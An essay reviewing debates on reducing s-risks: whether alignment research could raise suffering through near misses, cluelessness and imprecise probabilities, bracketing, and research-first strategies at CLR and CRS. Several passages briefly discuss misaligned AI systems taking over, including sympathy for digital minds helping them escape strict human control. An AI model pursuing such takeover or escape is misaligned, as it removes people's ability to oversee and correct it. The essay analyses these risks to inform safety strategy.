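Training therefore still required the model to write natural language, but now rewarded text that would get the lowest ratings. Ziegler and colleagues, who were asleep when this happened, reported that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The case shows that a simple coding mistake can make a system pursue the opposite of what people want without making it less competent. The mistake may have to be specific, however, since flipping only the overall score would usually have ruined the text. The stakes were low, since the model produced unpleasant writing, had no power to resist correction, and as far as anyone knows caused no suffering to any digital mind.

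We also can't infer from one bug how often such errors occur, or whether they would survive the testing that a powerful system should get. A complete reversal is fairly easy to notice when the system writes offensive text, but testers might miss a subtler error, such as a mistaken idea of which minds can suffer. And the bug doesn't show that better alignment makes near misses more likely, because it was a programming error unrelated to how well the model had learned human preferences.

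### How rare near misses would have to be

Gloor argues that alignment progress could turn failures far from the target into near misses. Even a small shift of this kind could matter. Suppose a misaligned future contains 10 units of suffering, an aligned one 5, and a near miss 1,000. Suppose also that alignment work moves 1 percentage point of probability from misaligned to aligned futures, and 0.1 points from misaligned futures to near misses.

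change in expected suffering = 0.01 × (5 − 10) + 0.001 × (1,000 − 10) = −0.05 + 0.99 = +0.94

The work is ten times as likely to produce an aligned future as a near miss, but it still raises expected suffering by 0.94 units. The next table varies only the size of the shift to near misses.

| Shift to near misses (percentage points) | Change in expected suffering |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.94 |
| 0.01 | +0.05 |
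| 0.005 | about 0 |
| 0.001 | −0.04 |
| 0 | −0.05 |

The sign changes at about 0.005 points, or roughly one near miss for every 200 successes. Probably no one can estimate the risk that precisely. Small probabilities like this are one reason for the general problem of sign uncertainty.

Other assumptions can also reverse the result. If misaligned AI systems tended to fight terrible wars, so that a misaligned future contained 100 units instead of 10, the original shifts would lower expected suffering by 0.05 units. If, as DiGiovanni tentatively believes, human-controlled futures contain slightly more suffering than misaligned ones, alignment raises expected suffering even without near misses. With 12 units in the aligned future and 10 in the misaligned one, moving 1 percentage point of probability from the misaligned future to the aligned one adds 0.02 units.

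The effect may also change as the field advances, because early work could turn wildly misaligned systems into near misses and later work could correct the remaining errors. In the example, moving 0.1 points from near misses to aligned futures would cut expected suffering by about 1 unit, 20 times as much as moving a whole point from misaligned to aligned futures. Work that finds and removes near misses therefore looks much better than work that only makes systems a little closer to what people intended, but it is hard to know which of these a given project will do.

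### Does the sign matter?

Gloor thinks people concerned about s-risks should worry less about whether additional alignment research raises or lowers those risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped. He also expects alignment research to affect s-risks less than the best targeted measures would, because its effect is indirect and could go either way. People with different values could therefore support a joint portfolio of work that aims for successful alignment and reduces s-risks on net.

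The point about companies makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. If companies would do nine-tenths of the same work anyway, the altruistic researchers in the example add 0.094 units instead of 0.94. Companies might also stop once their products are good enough to sell and leave the remaining near misses to others, in which case extra researchers might do more good than average. We can't tell which of these is true just from the fact that companies will pursue alignment.

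A project's effect can be large even when its sign is uncertain. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise or lower expected suffering by 0.94 units. Its expected effect is zero, but finding out which it would do before deciding whether to go ahead would reduce expected suffering by 0.47 units on average. Gloor partly allows for this by recommending work of uncertain sign when targeted measures can keep its risks in check and further research into the sign would add little. It is unclear whether alignment meets the second condition, since he also calls the relation between different alignment approaches and s-risks one of the most important questions to research.

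The portfolio argument is stronger. Gloor's proposals include hyperexistential separation, a design principle that would keep an AI's goals far enough from the worst possible ones that a simple error could not turn one into the other. Suppose the alignment work above raises the probability of a near miss from 1% to 1.1%. Combining that work with a safeguard would still reduce expected suffering if the safeguard turned more than about 9% of near misses into ordinary misaligned futures.

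But a package can reduce suffering even if one of its parts increases it. If the safeguard worked half the time, it would reduce suffering by 4.95 units alone and by 4.5 units combined with the extra alignment work. Someone who cared only about suffering would then choose the safeguard alone if they could. The alignment work would itself reduce suffering only if the safeguard stopped about 95% of near misses.

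In practice, people who prioritise reducing suffering probably couldn't get such a safeguard on their own. Only the people who build advanced AI can install it, and many of them want alignment to succeed for other reasons. Althaus and Gloor advise people who prioritise suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to flourish, and to work on preventing what could go wrong. That is a good reason not to oppose alignment research, even for someone who suspects that it slightly increases s-risks.

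It is a weaker reason to join that research instead of working on safeguards. The portfolio also depends on having safeguards that work. Gloor makes an exception for the possibility that even the researchers best placed to reduce s-risks can't make progress on them. In that case, the portfolio would contain the risks of alignment with nothing to offset them.

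## Can anyone tell whether an intervention helps or harms?

Alignment research is one example of sign uncertainty. Almost any attempt to reduce s-risks could backfire, and the people who make it probably won't live to see whether it did. Some philosophers conclude that we are clueless about whether our actions do more good than harm in the long run. If that were true of every action, reducing s-risks would not be tractable in any useful sense, because nobody could tell which projects reduce them and which increase them.

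### When unknown effects cancel out

A person can be unsure about the future without being clueless. Suppose a campaigner gives a talk about farm animals, and a listener stays late, misses her train, and meets her future husband on the next one. One of their descendants becomes a tyrant. Calling off the talk could also have produced a tyrant through some other chain of accidents. Since we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to lead to a tyrant, the two possibilities cancel in expectation, and the campaigner can decide based on the effects she can estimate. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) quotes William MacAskill as treating effects on who gets born the same way.

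The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes such cases from complex cluelessness, in which there are systematic reasons to expect both good and bad effects from an action and no clear way to weigh them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can either buy nets that protect children from malaria or fund wishes for critically ill children. The nets look far better. But saving lives may increase the population, which might speed up economic growth and technological progress, or might deplete resources and destabilise governments. These effects differ in cause and size, so there is no reason to expect the good ones to balance the bad ones.

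Most doubts about s-risk work are of this second kind. For example, aligned AI might prevent wars between machines, but a tyrant might use an obedient AI, and these two possibilities are not symmetrical.

### Effects nobody has thought of

A list of reasons on both sides may also leave out the decisive one. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) describes two ways this happens. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and we can describe others only so coarsely that we can't tell how good or bad they would be. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. In either future, the AI might or might not run minds that suffer.

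Dividing the outcomes into finer categories is of limited help, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future give 1,024 combinations of answers, and twenty give more than a million. Someone would still have to judge how good each combination is.

The possibilities we have thought of may also be a biased sample. DiGiovanni suggests that an urge to act could lead people to notice considerations that make a project look good, while some kinds of risk aversion could have the opposite effect. Personal interests, chance conversations and the views of a field's founders influence which possibilities people think of.

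One response is to treat the unknown effects as cancelling out, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that we can't do this once someone discovers a new effect, because the discovery is also evidence about the effects still undiscovered. Robi Rahman, commenting on the essay, answered that we would then know which way to correct our estimates and should correct them. Suppose seven of the last ten side effects researchers discovered were harmful (numbers in this section are invented unless a source is given). Rahman's reasoning suggests that we should expect more harm from the undiscovered ones. But the researchers may have been looking for problems, in which case the undiscovered effects could be better than the sample. DiGiovanni answers Rahman along these lines, saying that the evidence supports corrections in several directions and that their net effect is ambiguous.

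### Replacing a probability with a range

Philosophers often represent this state of mind with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability with a range. Suppose an action will either help by 1 unit or harm by 1 unit. If p is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Someone who puts p at 0.6 gets an expected value of 0.2 and should act. But if the evidence allows any p from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value lies anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The rule DiGiovanni uses ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. Neither acting nor doing nothing meets that condition, so we can't rank them.

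If p were exactly 0.5, the two options would be tied, and any small extra benefit would make the action better than doing nothing. With the range, adding a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 only moves the expected value to between −0.1 and +0.3, so the action still can't be ranked against doing nothing. Slightly encouraging news about a project therefore may not be enough to show that it is worth doing.

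Some options can still be ranked. If a second version of the project does 0.1 units more good than the original whatever p is, it is better under every probability, although neither version can be ranked against doing nothing. DiGiovanni doubts that we ever face such a clear comparison in practice, since any real difference between two projects could have far-reaching effects.

Kollin and colleagues argue that a single probability is often arbitrary, and that a range better reflects evidence compatible with many probabilities. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the range are also arbitrary, and calls his model the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind.

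People disagree about the crucial question of whether the range includes both good and bad expected values. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range includes a probability on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they understate how badly such work could backfire. He guesses that work on AI control could change the chance of AI permanently disempowering humans and settling space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he made these figures up, since his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ones. But if the upper end were −0.1 instead of +1, the work would at least reduce that risk on every estimate, so the answer depends heavily on how seriously one takes the unfavourable cases.

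### How promoting moral concern could backfire

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni describes Anni Leskelä's framework for finding where a plan could go wrong. An intervention is robust to the extent that the case for it being net positive doesn't rely on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. Outcome robustness means that moving a target variable in a given direction would be good. Implementation robustness means that the intervention would move the variable in that direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

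Four causal diagrams illustrate the framework, with arrows showing which factors increase or decrease others. Promoting concern for all sentient beings is a good test case because it looks clearly beneficial.

The diagram of a robust plan has only two arrows, both positive. One runs from the intervention to the target, and the other from the target to the value of the future. In this example, a campaign makes people care more about animals and digital minds, and this concern leads powerful people to prevent suffering. DiGiovanni argues that an s-risk can occur only if those who hold most of the power in the long-term future are not motivated enough to prevent it. This argument gives a good reason to expect concern to reduce incidental s-risks. It is less convincing for conflicts, because powerful agents might all dislike suffering and still fail to avoid a war.

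Another diagram adds a harmful arrow from the target to the value of the future, so the plan may not be outcome-robust. A civilisation that values the lives of animals or digital minds might create far more of them, and some could be miserable. Suppose people would create 1 billion digital minds without the campaign, 10% of them miserable, and 100 billion with it, 1% of them miserable. Each mind would be a tenth as likely to be miserable, but the number of miserable minds would rise from 100 million to 1 billion. Someone who cares only about suffering would regret this, while someone who thinks the 99 billion other lives outweigh the misery might be pleased. The near misses from the previous section could also become worse, because an AI trained to care about more kinds of beings could harm more kinds if it got their interests wrong.

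In the third diagram, the arrow from the intervention to the target represents harm, which here means that the campaign reduces concern. DiGiovanni warns that people with other values may respond to advocates by promoting those values instead. Their response could cancel out the campaign's effect, wasting the money, or outweigh it, so that concern falls. He also worries that promoting suffering-focused ethics could encourage some people to act on flawed models of the world as they try to reduce as much suffering as they can. A few such reckless actions could discredit the cause.

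In the last diagram, the intervention harms the future through a variable it was not meant to change. DiGiovanni's example is advocacy for digital minds, which could help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them human sympathy. People who regard AI systems as persons might object to keeping them under strict control. But misaligned systems might cooperate more with people who treat them well, so it is unclear even whether this side effect is good or bad.

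All three doubts can apply at once. Suppose the campaign could lower the share of powerful people who care about all sentient beings by up to 0.5 percentage points or raise it by up to 2. Each additional point could reduce expected suffering by up to 3 units or increase it by up to 1. Side effects could reduce suffering by up to 1 unit or increase it by up to 2. The table shows how the range of possible effects changes as researchers settle each question in turn.

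| What researchers have established | Cut in expected suffering |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 to 7 units |
| More concern cuts suffering, by 1 to 3 units per point | −3.5 to 7 units |
| Also, the campaign raises concern by 0.5 to 2 points | −1.5 to 7 units |
| Also, side effects add at most 0.25 units | 0.25 to 7 units |

Learning that moral concern is good hardly changes the worst case. The last row is the only one where the campaign is better than doing nothing on every estimate. DiGiovanni warns that people can easily conclude that a plan is robust because its target is good, or because it moves that target the right way, without checking for side effects.

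Advocates could reduce some of these dangers. DiGiovanni recommends presenting neglected arguments and thought experiments in ways that open-minded people with different views would welcome, which should provoke less opposition. He also thinks promoting a norm against risking immense suffering may be a robust strategy. Such a norm seems less likely than general enthusiasm for other minds to encourage people to create more of them. But with either approach, sympathy for AI systems could still help them take over.

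DiGiovanni thinks more targeted interventions, which block a specific path to an s-risk, are generally less likely to backfire because they affect only a few relatively well-understood factors. But broad interventions, such as promoting moral concern, depend less on a particular account of how an s-risk would come about. He thinks it is unclear which kind is better under deep uncertainty.

### The argument that no action is justified

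In 2025, DiGiovanni developed these doubts into a general argument about impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however distant. His 2026 restatement has three premises.

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
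- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason, and a best guess doesn't supply one.
- Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

Impartial altruism therefore doesn't justify preferring any action to any other, so it doesn't justify choosing an s-risk project over doing nothing. DiGiovanni thinks we can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

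The argument also undermines the reply to cluelessness in DiGiovanni's earlier guide, that people could influence which persistent state the world enters. He now argues that we can't predict precisely enough how we would affect a near-term lock-in, and that we picture the resulting states too coarsely to compare them.

### Using a best guess anyway

One reply is to insist on a single number. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that delaying is also a choice, so people can't put off choosing forever and have to turn their uncertainty into a decision. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. This seems right, since someone forced to pick between two sealed boxes still doesn't know which is better.

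Greg Lewis gives a more practical defence, arguing that people make better decisions when they use precise numbers. He points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and infers that similar thinking should give us guesses about which actions are best that are better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. The difference in feedback supports him, because a forecaster who gives a 60% probability to each of 100 events can later check whether about 60 of them happened, but nobody can do this with guesses about preventing s-risks.

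Refusing to rank options also exposes a donor to a money pump. Suppose she has project A and can't rank it against project B, or B against A−, which is A with $1 less funding. She may then swap A for B and B for A−, and end up with something plainly worse than A. DiGiovanni objects that this assumes she must judge each choice without regard to earlier ones. A donor who remembers that she had A can refuse the second swap, so the problem is less serious than it looks.

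If we rely on best guesses, enormous decisions can depend on probabilities supported by almost no evidence. Suppose a project would either reduce or increase suffering by a trillion units. If the probability that it reduces suffering is 0.51, its expected value is 20 billion units, but if the probability is 0.49, the expected value is −20 billion. Two careful people could easily differ by that much, and one would fund the project while the other would pay to stop it. DiGiovanni adds that anyone who relies on best guesses about total consequences should take account of as many strange considerations as possible. For s-risk work, these would include the behaviour of superintelligent AI and encounters with alien civilisations, any of which could change the answer.

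### Can we know a good strategy without knowing the outcome?

It may be easier to identify good strategies than to predict outcomes. In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding (2022) compares altruism to chess. Players can't foresee how a game will unfold, but they know they shouldn't give up pieces without good reason. Politicians, athletes and engineers also use strategies that work in many different circumstances.

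Vinding accepts that uncertainty about strategy grows when the aim is to help all sentient beings. He still expects it to be smaller than uncertainty about outcomes, because this is true of so many smaller endeavours. He adds that making a video game much larger often wouldn't change the best strategies, such as gathering resources and learning more. To reduce suffering, he proposes building a movement and its capacity, and promoting cooperation and concern for suffering.

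The analogy shows that we don't need to predict the future in detail, which answers the crudest version of the cluelessness objection. But chess players know the rules and what counts as a win, and their advice comes from an enormous number of finished games. We have no completed attempts to prevent s-risks to learn from. DiGiovanni says we can trust intuitive judgements about strategy if we understand the mechanisms deeply and have consistently succeeded in similar situations, and that neither is true here.

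Being less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes may not be enough either. Suppose the future could contain anything from 0 to a million units of suffering, while a strategy changes the expected amount by between −2 and +2 units. We are far less uncertain about the strategy's effect, but we still don't know whether to follow it, because it could either reduce or increase expected suffering.

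Vinding's reply therefore requires trusting rules of thumb far outside the conditions in which people tested them. Promoting cooperation is probably more reliable in those conditions than most such rules, since it benefits people with many different aims. Elias Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's essay, doubted that the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the intuitive benefits. That judgement is reasonable, but it is also the kind of best guess that DiGiovanni questions.

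Vinding doesn't want people to be complacent about harm, but thinks too much hesitation also has downsides. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, uses Vinding's argument and an earlier one by DiGiovanni about persistent states to suggest that cluelessness need not paralyse people who work on s-risks. DiGiovanni now rejects his own argument, so the case depends more on Vinding's. Ajantaival also warns against acting prematurely, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does.

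### Bracketing the effects we are clueless about

Many people would say that the donor in Mogensen's example should buy the nets, because saving a child's life is a clear benefit and we can't predict the effects on population. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory called bracketing. It sets aside the beneficiaries for whom we can't tell which option is better, and compares the options by their effects on the rest. It doesn't assume that the unclear effects cancel out.

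The table adapts their worked example.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor grants wishes, and a chance of anywhere from 10% to 80% if she buys nets. Granting wishes then has an expected value of 6, while buying nets has one between −60 and 45, so she can't rank them. If she brackets future people, the nets win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues put the lowest chance for the nets at 30%, but then future people never do better with the nets than with the wishes, so the donor wouldn't be clueless about them.)

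The theory has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we check each beneficiary separately and drop those about whom we are clueless. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups about which we are not clueless. The two versions can give different results, as the next table shows for a project that affects three people in one of two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
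| Ana | +3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 |
| Cal | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

If the chance of World 1 could be anything from 10% to 90%, we are clueless about whether the project is good for Ana and whether it is good for Ben. Under bottom-up bracketing, we ignore the effects on both of them and reject the project because it hurts Cal, even though it does more good than harm in either world. Under top-down bracketing, we consider all three people together and accept it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this kind of reason.

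Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might pay for each swap and end up back at A with less money. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version that applies to sequences of choices and avoids this problem.

It is harder to decide which effects to group together. DiGiovanni objects that the choice seems arbitrary. A campaigner could say she is confident about helping hens and clueless about everything else. She could instead pick out the future minds that will benefit if her campaign works as intended and say she is clueless about the rest, in which case the distant future counts after all. Kollin and colleagues limit this freedom by using individual beneficiaries, or regions of space and time, as their basic units, but someone still has to choose between the two.

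Kollin and colleagues themselves argue that bracketing favours helping beings in the near term over trying to improve the far future, which is its greatest drawback for work on s-risks. Someone who used it to judge a campaign to promote moral concern would count hens alive today and set aside the digital minds that the campaign might one day protect or endanger. Altruists who adopt bracketing could therefore avoid paralysis, but they might have to stop working on s-risks unless they can find an effect on the far future about which they are not clueless.

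### Where to draw the line

Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen effects, yet hardly anyone thinks we are clueless about all of them. DiGiovanni replies that there is a principled threshold for suspending judgement, which is when a comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse model. He thinks attempts to do what is best for everyone are beyond that threshold.

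*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, objects that there is no clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and those we don't. The objection is fair, because someone has to decide which ways of filling in the details are reasonable. It is also a reason to judge interventions one at a time rather than all at once. For example, a check could halt an AI's training if a bug reverses the sign of its score, as a bug once did at OpenAI. Such a check has a narrow target and few obvious side effects, so it seems easier to defend than a worldwide campaign to change moral values. DiGiovanni could still reply that safety measures may make AI companies complacent, but that danger looks small for a routine software test.

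*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry, argues that DiGiovanni makes a hard task harder when he judges actions by their effect on welfare everywhere. It recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. DiGiovanni considers reasons-based choice a relatively promising framework for criticising his argument. But anyone using it would still need a way to weigh the prospect of protecting digital minds against the risk of helping AI systems take over.

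Anyone who rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion should work out which premise is wrong, because the answer affects what to do next. If altruists need to consider only the effects they can weigh, they should arguably concentrate on near-term causes. If they can rely on best guesses about everything, they should look for interventions that still seem good after accounting for as many exotic possibilities as they can. They might also accept his standards but think that some cautious steps can meet them, such as saving money or doing research until the situation is clearer.

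## Are research and capacity building safe bets?

People who can't tell which interventions reduce s-risks might reasonably decide to find out before they intervene. The groups that work on s-risks have mostly done this, putting research and capacity building first. Capacity means the people, knowledge, money and connections that someone could use to reduce s-risks later. The groups reason that better-informed people can act later and make fewer mistakes. Learning also commits nobody to a course of action, whereas a law, a public campaign or a change in how companies train AI may be hard to undo.

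80,000 Hours says that current work on s-risks tends to be either research or movement building because information about them is so uncertain. It thinks a good understanding of the area is particularly important before people try to achieve substantive goals.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's (CRS) *Strategic plan* makes capacity building "over long timescales" the goal. The plan is inspired by patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give it away later. CRS points to the lack of reliable feedback on attempts to influence the distant future, and it avoids committing to one scenario because it doesn't know whether, when or in what form powerful AI will arrive. It doesn't mind who does the research, and would like a larger project spread over many academic disciplines.

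Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, surveys moral advocacy, political reform, AI safety and other options. He then suggests that the most important thing may be to put compassionate people in the future in a better position to act. By this he means building a stable movement with healthy norms, contacts with influential people, and more knowledge about how to reduce suffering, not simply recruiting as many people as possible.

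The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focuses on a narrower kind of capacity. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) expected many promising technical measures to depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. They therefore planned to devote most of CLR's research that year to what they called capacity-building research, meaning language-model experiments whose value outsiders could easily judge. These experiments would give CLR relevant expertise and working relationships with those groups. On this approach, an experiment can be useful even if it reveals little about s-risks, because it may make people who could later install a safeguard more willing to listen to CLR.

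### The value of finding out first

Suppose an action is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm (numbers in this section are invented unless a source is given). Acting without further research has an expected value of zero, the same as doing nothing. Now suppose that researchers can tell whether the action helps or harms with 70% accuracy, using resources that would otherwise do 1 unit of good. Half the time, they will conclude that it helps, and acting on that conclusion has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. The other half of the time, they will conclude that it harms, and people will do nothing. The plan is therefore worth 2 units on average, or 1 after subtracting the good the resources would otherwise have done.

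More generally, if p is the chance beforehand that the action helps and q is the accuracy of the research,

net value = 10 × (p + q − 1) − 1

If p is 0.5, the research breaks even at 60% accuracy. At 50% accuracy it is no better than a coin toss, so the whole unit is wasted.

An answer is useful only if it arrives while people can still act on it. If the chance of that is d and the research is 70% accurate, the plan is worth 2d − 1, which is positive only when d is more than one half. More accurate research is worthwhile at a lower d.

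| Accuracy | Value before the cost | Chance of arriving in time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 4 | 25% |

Research is worth most to people who are undecided. If the action already had a 60% chance of helping, acting at once would be worth 2 units. Doing the research first would also be worth 2 units after its cost, but only if the answer were certain to arrive in time, so any risk of a late answer would make it better to act at once. The case for doing research first is therefore strong for s-risks mainly because people know so little about which actions help.

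### Could we be clueless about research too?

The 70% is the weakest part of the example, because nobody knows how accurate research on s-risks is. A reader raised a related difficulty in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni. The reader asked whether we are clueless about movement building only because nobody has developed the right theory yet, or because nobody could validate one even in principle, since we never observe how good the far future turns out to be. In the first case, research may eventually become accurate enough to be worth doing. In the second, it might already be accurate, but nobody could know whether to trust it.

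DiGiovanni's argument for cluelessness applies to the choice between any two actions, including whether to do research. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* describes this as hard to accept, because learning helps with almost any goal, so it would be strange if altruists couldn't justify even basic learning or other "low-footprint" ways of building capacity. DiGiovanni uses that term for steps such as saving money, or doing research and sharing it selectively.

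The formula supports this reply up to a point. Suppose the evidence allows any p from 0.4 to 0.6. Acting at once is then worth between −2 and +2 units, so we can't rank it against doing nothing. But doing the research first is worth between 0 and 2 units and is at least as good as either alternative for every p in the range, so it can be justified even when direct action can't.

This result depends on knowing that the accuracy is 70%. If it could be anything from 55% to 85%, doing the research first is worth between −1.5 and +3.5 units, and we can't rank it against doing nothing either. Anyone who considers research a safe bet must assume that it is at least somewhat reliable, which nobody has been able to check.

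DiGiovanni also thinks that saving money and doing research have side effects. If one donor saves her money for a better opportunity, others may copy her, and an urgent project that would have worked may go without funding. A researcher who spends years studying an intervention might later carry it out because it is familiar, instead of doing something better. He grants that these worries can look like nitpicking. They seem smaller than the side effects of a worldwide campaign, and in that sense research is safer than direct action. But any one study's benefit to the distant future may be small too, so having smaller side effects doesn't show that research does more good than harm.

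### How capacity can disappear

Comparing movement building to patient philanthropy makes it look better than it is, because invested money can grow, while people tend to leave movements. A fund that earns 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. Without new recruits, a movement that loses a tenth of its members each year has 35% of them left after ten years and 12% after twenty.

Money isn't much use without people to spend it well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) reported that its grant fund had made six grants worth $221,306 in its first application round. The fund held another $600,000 it hadn't been able to disburse, partly because CLR had failed to hire someone to help with grantmaking.

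Knowledge can also be lost when the people who have it leave, especially if they haven't published it. CLR has already had to cut back its community building because people left.

People who stay in research may use their skills on other problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hired a researcher from its 2025 summer fellowship. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), he has been on sabbatical since May to work with Arcadia Impact's alignment team, and the move may become permanent. This could still serve CLR's purpose if he persuades his new colleagues to take s-risks seriously. If he only does alignment work they would have done anyway, most of his capacity is lost to s-risk reduction, and it is unclear whether alignment work raises or lowers s-risks.

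A worse possibility is that a larger movement might gain money and influence because of one set of values and later use them for another. The Center for Reducing Suffering tries to guard against this by caring about the movement's stability, social norms and culture as well as its size. That is sensible, but it will take decades to find out whether the norms hold. Written work is less vulnerable, since a good book remains available to anyone who wants to reduce suffering even if the group that produced it dissolves or changes its mind.

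### Dangerous ideas and lasting hostility

Research on how to prevent harm can help people who want to cause it. Baumann considers threats, whether made for extortion or during an escalating conflict, one of the most plausible ways for the worst outcomes to arise, and he recommends studying how to prevent them. But an analysis of which threats succeed would help both the people making them and their targets. CLR has studied which training conditions might make AI systems spiteful. Developers could use such findings to avoid those conditions, but a malicious developer could use them to create a spiteful system.

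The usual answer is to share risky findings only with people who need them. This limits the danger, but it also means that fewer people can find mistakes. In February 2026, for example, CLR held a workshop on its proposals for AI companies. People from outside CLR said that the underlying concepts needed more clarification and stressed the importance of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR changed its plans as a result. If it had kept the proposals to itself, it might have taken them to companies without fixing those problems.

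Movement building carries a different danger. Baumann warns that overly controversial efforts to widen moral concern could cause a serious and possibly permanent backlash, which would make later advocacy harder. A severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to an s-risk. For similar reasons, he excludes attempts to stop technological progress altogether from his list of promising interventions.

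CLR decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, partly because of feedback it had requested from others who cared about the long-term future, and partly because it considered research more pressing. It also wrote guidelines for discussing pessimistic views of the future. These recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and the value of cooperation, and anticipating misunderstandings. CLR wanted anyone who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing to share its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence.

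CLR also had a financial motive for the guidelines. It developed them with Nick Beckstead, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, and expected them to make major funders more interested in s-risks. Some people in CLR's network were unhappy with the guidelines, and CLR later admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically. Having to keep funders and allies comfortable may stop a group from alienating the public, but it may also discourage the group from saying things it has good reason to believe.

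The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has recently become more outspoken. In a fundraising post, CRS (2025) described new efforts to reach wider audiences, including a newsletter. Its page *How can we best reduce suffering?* shows that by July 2026 it was running an online introductory course on suffering-focused ethics to help build a community. A course for people who choose to enrol seems very unlikely to cause lasting hostility. Greater publicity would be riskier, since reckless advocates could discredit the cause.

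Staying quiet has drawbacks too. CRS argues that people routinely ignore the interests of beings without political power, which makes it hard to win support for measures that would help them. If work on this starts only after digital minds become a political issue, other people will already have framed the debate, perhaps badly.

### When is it safe to act?

Anyone who plans to learn before acting needs a way to tell when they have learned enough. CLR calls its work on this problem "strategic readiness". Taylor and Cook described it as understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. They expected it to involve nearcasting, which means planning for advanced AI as if it arrived soon in a world much like today's. They also expected CLR to explore different scenarios and model the effects of interventions to identify the conditions in which to intervene.

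By the end of 2025, CLR had developed several frameworks for these decisions, including the distinction between outcome and implementation robustness. It had also studied safe Pareto improvements, its favoured approach to preventing conflict between AI systems. These are changes to how parties bargain that should leave none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. CLR studied when AI systems would fail to use them by default, and when efforts to promote them might undermine them.

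For 2026, CLR planned to work out when it could safely put its research on bargaining and on the personas of AI models into practice. It would analyse how each line of research might backfire and watch for real-world developments showing that the research was ready to use. It hoped to hire a researcher to continue the work.

Suppose a company wants to train its AI to make fewer threats. Researchers might decide that this is safe only if tests can show that the training doesn't also make the AI give in to threats more easily. The company would then have a reason to wait and a specific test to develop. If the AI later passed that test, the company would no longer have that reason to wait.

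Conditions like these are a good answer to the worry that "learn first" means "never act", at least if people set them in advance. But CLR has kept much of its strategic readiness work private, so outsiders can't judge its conditions or check whether it acts when they are met. Its mid-2026 update lists two research streams, model personas and safe Pareto improvements, but not strategic readiness, although one of the summer fellows was working on the big-picture strategy of reducing s-risks. The strategic readiness work may have continued within those two streams.

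### Does deferral ever end?

The argument for learning first can be repeated every year, but in principle the value of information limits how long research should continue. Suppose the research in the example finds that the action helps, which raises the chance that it does from 50% to 70%. Acting now is worth 4 units. Paying for a second study of the same quality, and acting only if it also finds that the action helps, is worth 3, so people should stop researching and act. If the first study finds harm, a second one isn't worth its cost either, and they should drop the idea. Researchers who want to continue should therefore be able to say what they might learn and how it would change their decision.

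A study often raises new questions instead of settling the original one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, written when the group was called the Foundational Research Institute, said that the group would eventually have to focus on an intervention aimed directly at improving the world.

CLR's recent work shows how easily that point can be delayed. At the end of 2025, CLR planned to turn its proposals on safe Pareto improvements into concrete requests that AI companies could act on. After the February workshop, it instead produced a new research agenda, which it published in April. CLR then found it had too few people to make much progress on it, so it turned to building capacity. In August 2026, it ran a four-week online course for people who might join the work.

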